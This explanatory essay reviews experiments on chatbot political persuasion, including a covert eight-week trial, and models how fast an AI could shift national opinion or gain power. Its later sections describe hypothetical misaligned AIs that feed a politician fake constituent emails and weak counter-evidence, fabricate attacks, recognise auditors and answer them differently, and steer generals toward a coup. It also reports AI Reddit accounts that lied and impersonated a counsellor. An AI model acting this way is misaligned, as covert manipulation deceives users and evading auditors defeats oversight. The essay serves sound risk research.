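People move by different amounts, so their starting answers and the average shift are not enough to calculate the change in support. An average rise of ten points could come from one person in five jumping from 20 to 70, which would convert a fifth of the public, or from existing supporters becoming surer of their view, without converting anyone. Calculating the change in support requires each person's answers from before and after.

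Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts and reported that AI moved people by about 13 scale points on average. Among those who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. The conversations did not necessarily cause all of these switches, because some people change their answer when asked the same question twice.

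A yes-or-no measure avoids the conversion, but researchers still have to decide how to classify people in the middle. If "neutral" counts as not supporting a policy, someone who moves one step on a five-point scale, from neutral to mild support, counts as a new supporter.

### Trials on policies and candidates

The largest of these experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told the model which side to argue, and the chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved by an average of 9.4 scale points, or 15.2 if they had disagreed at the start.

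Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chat with GPT-4.5 moved people by about 10.5 scale points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.9. The size of the model mattered less than its later training. They estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o, which they took to be equal in size, differed by 3.5. They also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, which matched one of the GPT-4o versions.

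Voters choosing between candidates were harder to move, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 5,800 people took part, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows the difference in each candidate's vote between people who talked to that candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the rival's.

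| Election | Candidate | Difference in intended vote, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | +3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | +2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | +8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | +9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | +9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | +6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of one. People's intentions shifted 2.1 points toward Harris after a single chat with the pro-Harris chatbot, and 1.4 points toward Trump after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the shifts were 5.0 points toward Carney and 7.2 toward Poilievre. Firm opinions of the American candidates, which also limit the effect of ordinary campaigning, may partly explain why the shifts were smaller in the United States.

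The American chatbots also led a candidate's existing supporters to rate their chance of voting about two and a half points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings had little room to rise, since at least half of Trump's supporters had already put their chance at 100.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, counted supporters directly in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge residents. Support was 20 percentage points higher than in a control group that watched an unrelated video. A human advocate's video on the same side raised support by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement the researchers had tested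 earlier.

The comparison favours the chatbots because they had more time. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI. The comparison shows that a conversation can persuade more than an advertisement, but a campaign can show advertisements to people who would never agree to a conversation.

### Signing and donating

A change of opinion might not affect what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could change behavior, using eight real petitions and 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade people to sign, while a control group chatted with AI about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The chatbots raised the share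 of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

These results need no conversion, but they do not measure how many people changed their minds. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition but had not yet acted on it, while opinion changed mainly among people who had not supported it. Among the 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment, those that changed opinion most were no better at producing signatures, and the same was true of the eight strategies in the second experiment. With so few combinations and strategies, a moderate link between changing opinion and producing signatures could have gone unnoticed.

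The actions also took little effort, with signing requiring only a few moments. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a tedious clicking task that raised money for the petition's sponsor, the chatbots added only about two clicks out of a possible 100. That effect was no longer detectable when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

### AI against trained people

To compare AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned British participants to discuss one of ten policies with an AI system or a human persuader. The debaters had chosen the policies they expected to argue best. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

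| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Effect in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations in a typical career so far | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and eight of coaching | 9.7 |
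| AI systems | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters question the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two studies, and none was higher than the AI average.

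AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

### Facts matter more than tailoring

The AI systems were more persuasive than the coached debaters when they wrote normally, replying almost at once with about 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made them write like the debaters, with replies of about 55 words after a wait of a minute and a half, the two were equally persuasive. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

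This test changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Other evidence suggests it was the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, although group averages hide most of the variation between individuals. In the 2025 experiments, models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 scale points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than giving facts.

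Tailoring messages to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personal information added 0.43 scale points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote for a particular reader were no more persuasive overall than general ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

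One likely reason a profile of the listener adds little is that the chatbot can learn much of the same information by asking. People tell it what they think, and it answers their objections. A long list of facts is more likely to include one that matters to the listener, and it may also make the case look strong. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

Facts make AI more persuasive on many policy questions, but telling a model to use more of them can backfire. Chen and colleagues found no overall gain from the same fact-based instructions, which raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. When Lin and colleagues told some chatbots in Canada to avoid facts and evidence, the gain for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5, but there was no clear difference for Carney. On petitions, the fact-based instructions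 produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, so facts seem to do little to get supporters to sign.

### More facts, more errors

The models' claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. Across the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% under other instructions to 56% under instructions to use facts in one experiment, and from 82% to 72% in another.

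Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 scale points. Conversations under these conditions contained about 22 claims, of which between six and seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

The errors appear to be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the comparison with experts, however, people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

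### How much of the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades within weeks. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a similar figure for the American election experiment, in which about a third of the shift remained some weeks later.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 15% of AI's effect therefore remained, though given sampling error the plausible range is roughly 3% to 26%. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

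These results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of it remained after each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but a small part of the change seems to last.

Talking politics with a chatbot does not always change opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Some conversations changed how people felt about the parties, but none measurably changed their own position on the issue. Nearly all the changes in feeling had disappeared a month later. The effect on positions was probably limited because the chatbots voiced disagreement without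 making a sustained effort to persuade, and because participants had chosen issues that mattered to them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers arranged for people to talk with persuasive chatbots. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might not achieve the same effects. A company that wanted to secretly influence its users would have to work its arguments into whatever they chose to talk about.

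Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested stealth AI persuasion with their own chatbot service. It offered web search, voice conversations and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 3,160 people in the experiment were mostly Californians, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to one. They spent four weeks getting used to the service, and some brought over their preferences from another chatbot.

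The researchers then split them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fitted naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instructions.
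- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into ordinary conversations about work and money. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The table compares the results, partly in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread.

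| Measure of the effect | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Steps on a five-step answer scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no measure | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error for the yes-or-no measure | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The yes-or-no measure counts support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and any other answer, including neutral, as a vote against. The chatbot argued against each person's own view, so nearly everyone started on the opposite side from the chatbot and had room to switch. If a campaign pushed one answer on an evenly divided public, half of its audience would already agree.

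The covert effect barely passed the researchers' significance test on the three-question scale. On the yes-or-no measure, it could easily have been zero, though the margin of error also allows for an effect of three or more percentage points. The data do rule out an effect close to that of the open conversation.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter the message, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

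Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Assuming that people who never heard the argument did not change their views, the effect on those who heard it was about 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Zaller distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, and the chatbot did worse than the open conversation on both.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from fading. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14. These people were not a random group, so the figure is only suggestive. The covert arguments were also brief. Sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

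The instruction worked better when the researchers made sure the subject came up. In an earlier trial on the same service, they paid people to discuss social media and secretly told the chatbot to stress social media's benefits for mental health. These people's opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was too small to distinguish from zero.

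Repetition had no visible cumulative effect. Velez and colleagues asked one of the basic income questions every week. Across seven weekly surveys, the difference between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no upward trend. The estimates were precise enough to detect a large cumulative effect, but not a very small one.

People whose earlier conversations had offered the most opportunities to raise the subject were no more persuaded than those whose conversations had offered the fewest. However, they heard only about one more argument on average (1.9 compared with 0.8), so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of hearing dozens.

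### Suspicion

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to agree that their chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them. Both differences were about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group was also a little less willing to recommend the service or continue using it. The open conversation's effect on perceived persuasion was about 12 times as large as the covert conversation's.

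Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because arguing more often or more forcefully would make its efforts easier to detect and could drive users away. The evidence that users would leave is weaker. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others, but the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay. The experiment measured whether people intended to leave, but could not show how many would have left if they were unpaid.

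Velez and colleagues acknowledge that views on basic income are unusually easy to change and that the payments and suggested topics in their experiment created extra opportunities for persuasion. They would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

Other features made persuasion harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or steer them towards slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and they knew the study might include persuasive information. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 21 points lasted.

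### Politics in everyday use

A chatbot could argue at greater length without arousing suspicion if users raised politics themselves, but they seldom do. Anthropic, whose figures Velez and colleagues cite, examined 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%.

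At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks, and politics or social issues, broadly defined, about once every 12 days. These are averages, and a few enthusiasts may account for many of these conversations. Zaller's work suggests that they are among the hardest people to persuade.

The figures from the field test were similar, and varied by subject.

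| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% |
| Economic problems | 1.8% |
| The 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% |
| The war with Iran | 0.7% |
| Immigration | 0.3% |
| Abortion | 0.04% |

### Longer and more personal use

Chatbots that remember their users might become more persuasive as people grow closer to them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked an AI model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. Repeated use, rather than personalisation, was the main cause of changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people.

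The personalised versions did affect how people sought advice and how much they told the chatbot about themselves. That could matter for persuasion, but the study did not involve politics and lasted only five days, while people may use the same assistant for years.

The field test provides a little evidence on whether people are more easily persuaded by a service they trust. During the first four weeks, average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert arguments later moved people who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021, but this difference could be due to chance.

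## From past rates to a pace for AI persuasion

Eight weeks of covert argument barely changed anyone's view of basic income, so AI may be no faster than parties, churches and advertisers at changing a whole country's opinion. If so, past polling gives a baseline pace for AI persuasion. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.7 percentage points per year. At that pace, an AI system would need about 21 years to raise support for a cause from 25% to 60%, compared with three and a half years at ten points per year. People would have far more time to notice and oppose the slower campaign.

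The argument for using past rates in this way has four steps:

1. The polling record shows how fast mass opinion can move.
2. AI persuasion works through the same channels as human persuasion and meets the same resistance.
3. Gaining power by persuasion requires moving mass opinion a long way.
4. An AI system would therefore need years to gain power this way, unless a crisis intervened.

Writers who fear an AI takeover usually reject at least one of the first three steps. Most of them worry about a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects many of the earliest routes to takeover to depend on superhuman persuasion. Linch means persuasion clearly better than that of the most gifted people, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person, and not anything like hypnosis. Tadepalli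 (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it surpassed people in general intelligence.

### Campaigns that cancel out

Nearly every rate in the polling record is the net result of rival campaigns pushing opinion in opposite directions. Suppose supporters of a policy add five points a year and opponents take away 3.3. Polls would show a rise of 1.7 points a year, the same as if supporters added two points and opponents took away 0.3. Removing the opponents would roughly triple the pace in the first case but barely change it in the second. We therefore can't infer from the net rate alone how fast a persuader without serious rivals could move opinion.

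AI might create such a persuader. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* suggests that if every ideology had equally good AI tools for winning converts, the balance between them might stay the same. But it says access will probably be uneven, because larger movements have more money and data for building the tools, and the tools improve with use. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) adds that regulation could tip the balance. If governments banned companies from using the most persuasive systems, the advantage might pass to states and criminals.

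The usual reply is that rivals will have AI too. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk essay predicts that the tools and the defences against them will improve gradually together, with only a modest shift in the balance. A large advantage in resources also hasn't always moved opinion. Opponents of same-sex marriage had several times as much money as its supporters and still lost ground for decades. But support for the SALT II treaty fell by 19 points in five months after experts attacked it on the news, so a dominant voice may matter most on subjects that people know little about.

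Past rates are therefore a reasonable guide while several companies and parties compete with similar tools, but a poor one if a single system gets far ahead. Countries where one party has controlled the press for decades would be a better test of unopposed persuasion, but most long polling series come from the United States.

### Advisers that people rely on

Human persuaders meet resistance partly because people know that someone is trying to persuade them. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a writer who has run role-playing exercises about advanced AI expects people to trust AI because its advice will usually be right, and rejects the image of AI as a salesman.

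In the essay's hypothetical scenario, a busy politician once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later, the AI reports that one of the politician's longtime advisers is secretly disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences. A think-tank report, written with AI, criticises the adviser's record, and emails from constituents, some of them fake, demand action on an issue that the adviser had recommended ignoring. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI presents the weakest it can find. The six sources that seem to agree all trace back to the same AI.

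In Zaller's terms, this AI has an advantage at both stages of persuasion. It controls which messages the politician receives, and the politician accepts its claims because of its record. A politician who distrusted it would also be at a disadvantage, since rivals who trusted their AI would work faster. According to the writer, the AI could make people believe something surprising but plausible, such as an adviser's betrayal, but could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

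AI could also remove an old limit on persuasion, the time people have for one-on-one conversation. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the days of the early language model GPT-3, compares the possible influence of an AI companion or assistant to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. In response to the finding that persuasion fades, the essay argues that an AI wouldn't need to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people trusted it more than other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

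Most ideas spread slowly because each convert has to persuade the next, but an AI with many users could reach all of them at once. Burtell and Woodside argue that a system able to persuade millions of people directly might change mass opinion quickly, before political institutions could adapt.

### Attention and resistance

Other writers think these scenarios take people's attention for granted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and expects getting people to listen to be harder. Tadepalli points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can already use AI that outperforms expert persuaders in trials, but finds no evidence of such persuasion outside those trials. Linch observes that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work, whereas programmers adopted it very quickly.

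A covert test on Reddit is an exception. Linch (2026) recounts in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. They also lied, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had come for an argument, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The result fits Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle, but also suggests that the persuasive ability seen in trials can carry over to ordinary life once people are listening.

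People may also notice the persuasion and push back. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer their users' beliefs, but it also illustrates how easily people notice a clumsy attempt. It is weak evidence about subtle attempts, because the successful ones would go unnoticed.

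Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. This should work against a company that changes a chatbot's instructions, but a misaligned AI might recognise the auditors and answer them differently.

Arguing harder could also make an assistant less pleasant to use. The researchers took 437 messages that their covert chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, and generated a second reply to each with instructions to persuade openly. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer rated the covert reply higher in 67% of cases. This is only a prediction, but it is consistent with the small drop in users' willingness to keep using the covert chatbot.

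*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* expresses doubt that truth will win out, citing how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. But the tobacco companies eventually lost that argument with the public. This suggests that pushback works slowly, so it would help against a 20-year campaign but do little against a six-month one.

Existing trials mostly support the claim that people resist persuasion by AI much as they resist other persuasion. But participants had used the assistants for weeks at most. None of the trials tested whether people would be as resistant to an AI that had given them good advice for years, so either answer is a guess.

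### Reach, effect and persistence

A short calculation can turn a trial result into a change in national opinion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise earlier research for measuring only how people respond to a message, and ignoring whether they would ever receive it. Allowing for both, and for fading and opposition, the shift in national support is

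$$\Delta S=r\times e\times p-c$$

where *r* is reach, *e* is the initial effect on the people reached, *p* is persistence, and *c* is the support lost to counter-persuasion. If an AI has an open conversation with 10% of the public, each conversation is as effective as the 21-point one on basic income, and a third of the effect lasts, then

$$\Delta S=0.10\times 21\times\tfrac{1}{3}-0=0.7\text{ percentage points}$$

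Repeated every year with different people, this would be a rate of 0.7 points per year, about three times the median for American attitudes. It depends on several assumptions:

- The 10% reach is an invented figure.
- The 21 points come from volunteers, mostly Californians, talking about a policy on which few people have firm views.
- The one-third persistence comes from other trials after about a month. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees for immigrants, for example, a 13-point effect fell to about five points. If only 15% lasts, as in the ten-month follow-up of AI and expert persuaders, the shift is 0.3 points.
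- Nobody argues back, and people who have no conversation don't change their views.

The 21 points also came from arguing against each person's prior view. A real campaign argues for one answer, so it can only convert people who don't already hold it. If the public is evenly divided and the chatbot is equally persuasive in both directions, the effect halves to 10.5 points, and the national shift falls from 0.7 points to 0.35. Persuasion may also be easier in one direction. In Velez and colleagues' trial, the open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by only 0.22, so a campaign against the policy might have done better than one in favour.

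Reaching 10% of the public may be harder than persuading them. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 (0.9%) sent at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 lasting votes, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. These estimates may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond more to universities than to other organisations.

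The researchers estimated that chatbots cost between $48 and $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that advertisements would keep only 1% of their survey-experiment effect on YouTube, while chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about advertisements, whose answers ranged up to 60%, with a median of 14%. Using the median instead would cut the estimated cost of advertising to about $7 per vote, far below that of chatbots.

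### Why one point in eight weeks is not 6.5 points a year

A company that already runs a popular assistant can reach people without advertisements. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. Such a company could try covert persuasion, which produced an estimated one-point shift in eight weeks. If opinion kept shifting at that rate, which it may not, the change would be 6.5 points in a year, nearly four times the pace on same-sex marriage.

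The estimate is too uncertain to multiply. Its margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the same multiplication gives anything from a 10-point fall to a 24-point rise.

Multiplying also assumes that every eight weeks would add another full point. The weekly surveys showed no such build-up, and part of any gain would fade. If each eight-week period added one point, but only a third of the accumulated gain remained by the next, the total would level off at 1.5 points.

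The researchers also sped up exposure in the trial by adding news stories and suggested topics partway through. They estimated that reaching the same share of people without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

Finally, the one-point shift applies to users of a single service who each heard arguments against their own view. Suppose 30% of adults use the service, opinion is evenly divided, and the company pushes one answer. Only the half of users who disagree with that answer would shift, so national opinion would move by 1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15 points. A company that argued more often or trained its model to persuade might achieve more, but this trial can't show how much.

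### What it would take to beat the record

The table gives the share of the public that an AI would have to reach each year to exceed three historical rates of opinion change. The rates are 1.1 points per year, the average for GSS questions with a trend; 1.7 points, the rate for same-sex marriage; and 10 points, which opinion has rarely reached outside a crisis. The calculation assumes one open conversation per person, no counter-persuasion and, as before, a 21-point effect on people who initially disagree.

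| Public opinion at the start | Share of the effect that lasts | To beat 1.1 | To beat 1.7 | To beat 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone disagrees | All | 5% | 8% | 48% |
| Nearly everyone disagrees | One third | 16% | 24% | Impossible |
| Nearly everyone disagrees | 15% | 35% | 54% | Impossible |
| Evenly divided | All | 10% | 16% | 95% |
| Evenly divided | One third | 31% | 49% | Impossible |
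| Evenly divided | 15% | 70% | Impossible | Impossible |

In the cases marked "impossible" in the table, even a conversation with every adult would not be enough. An AI that can hold long political conversations with a large part of the public looks able to beat the slower historical rates. Ten points per year would require nearly half the public to have such a conversation, even if none of the effect faded. An AI could also reach that rate with a stronger effect. If a third of the effect lasts and every adult in an evenly divided public takes part, the conversations would have to win over 60% of the people who disagree, almost three times the effect in the trial.

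Opposition raises all of these thresholds. If one AI reaches 10% of an evenly divided public and an equally persuasive rival reaches 8%, opinion shifts by a net 0.07 points, compared with 0.35 if the first AI had no rival.

Repeated conversations can have a larger effect than a single one, because each can add to what remains of the earlier gains. Suppose an AI talks to everyone in an evenly divided public once a month, each conversation adds 10.5 points of support, and a third of the total gain lasts until the next month. Support would rise by almost 16 points within a few months and then level off. The true figure would be lower, since fewer opponents would remain to convert, and no trial has shown that the fifth conversation works as well as the first.

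An AI in this position could exceed nearly every peacetime rate of opinion change in its first year and still fall well short of the 44-point rise in support for same-sex marriage. To sustain that pace for decades, it would need to reach more people, become more persuasive or make its gains permanent. Converts might help by persuading their friends, an effect the formula leaves out.

### Exploiting a crisis

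A crisis weakens two of the limits in this calculation, because the event itself reaches almost everyone and a persuader needs the effect to last only until the vote or decision. The table rows that assume no fading are therefore the best guide to a referendum held the next day. Finnish support for joining NATO rose by 34 points in about six months, far more than any amount of AI conversation would produce at measured rates.

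An AI could prepare a proposal and wait for a crisis that suits it. The Patriot Act shows how quickly a legislature can act in a crisis and how long the resulting law can last. A misaligned AI might also report attacks that never happened, like the supposed second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

However, it is hard to control how a crisis changes opinion. The American public did not rally behind the attack on Iran in 2026, even though the president had every opportunity to make the case for it. Threats also tend to increase support for defence and hostility towards the attacker, which helps an AI only if those shifts serve its goals. If people came to see AI as the threat, the same reaction would turn them against it.

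People might also ask their chatbots more political questions during a crisis, which would create more opportunities for persuasion. There was little sign of this in the field trial, where only 0.7% of conversations were about the war with Iran, but the first and most intense phase of the fighting had ended months earlier.

### Persuading a few people

These calculations matter less if an AI doesn't need the public. Tadepalli describes a classic fear that an AI unable to act in the world itself could convince people to act for it. The politician with the supposedly disloyal adviser is an example, since a single person's decision could remove an obstacle. Others imagine an AI that supports several ambitious politicians or officials at once and puts more effort into whichever makes progress. The staff and leaders of AI companies would be obvious targets, because they control the systems everyone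 else uses.

An AI could also change what people expect one another to do. Linch gives the example of a general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup. If every general believes this, they can all end up supporting it. None of them has changed their mind about whether a coup is a good idea, so an opinion poll beforehand would show no change.

Officials don't always need public consent to act. Florida's surgeon general, for example, announced an end to school vaccine mandates although most parents in the state wanted to keep them. Defenders of the baseline can reply that no official acts alone, since ministers need colleagues, courts and civil servants to go along with them, and that elected leaders eventually face voters. Even with these constraints, a plan that works through a few officials may not need the whole country's agreement, and the polling record is a guide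 only to how long winning that agreement would take.

Even a plan that depends on voters may need to persuade very few of them. If 0.7% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 1.4 points, enough to reverse a close result. Velez and colleagues make a similar point about the small effect they found.

Persuaded leaders could also bring their followers with them. Suppose two parties each have the support of 45% of adults. An AI convinces the leaders of one party, perhaps a few dozen people, to back a policy, and within a year support for the policy rises by 20 points among that party's voters. That alone raises national support by nine points. If support among the other party's voters falls by ten points in reaction, the net gain is 4.5 points, still more than twice the annual pace on same-sex marriage.

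The 20 points in this example are generous but plausible. Republican support for requiring the measles vaccine in schools fell by 22 points in under four years, and Democrats' trust in the CDC fell by 58 points in one year after a new administration took it over. Neither case proves that leaders caused the change, and in another case, Barack Obama's endorsement of same-sex marriage had no detectable extra effect on Democrats. An AI that captured a party's leaders might change opinion quickly, but the party's followers could still refuse to go along.

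No trial has tested AI persuasion on ministers, generals or the heads of companies, so estimates of the danger come from judgement. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that the threat from persuasion is roughly a tenth as large as the threat from other failures to control AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives a 5% chance that persuasion tools will turn out to be a more important problem than misaligned AI.

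Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do AI research without human help. An AI that capable might also have faster ways to gain power than persuasion.
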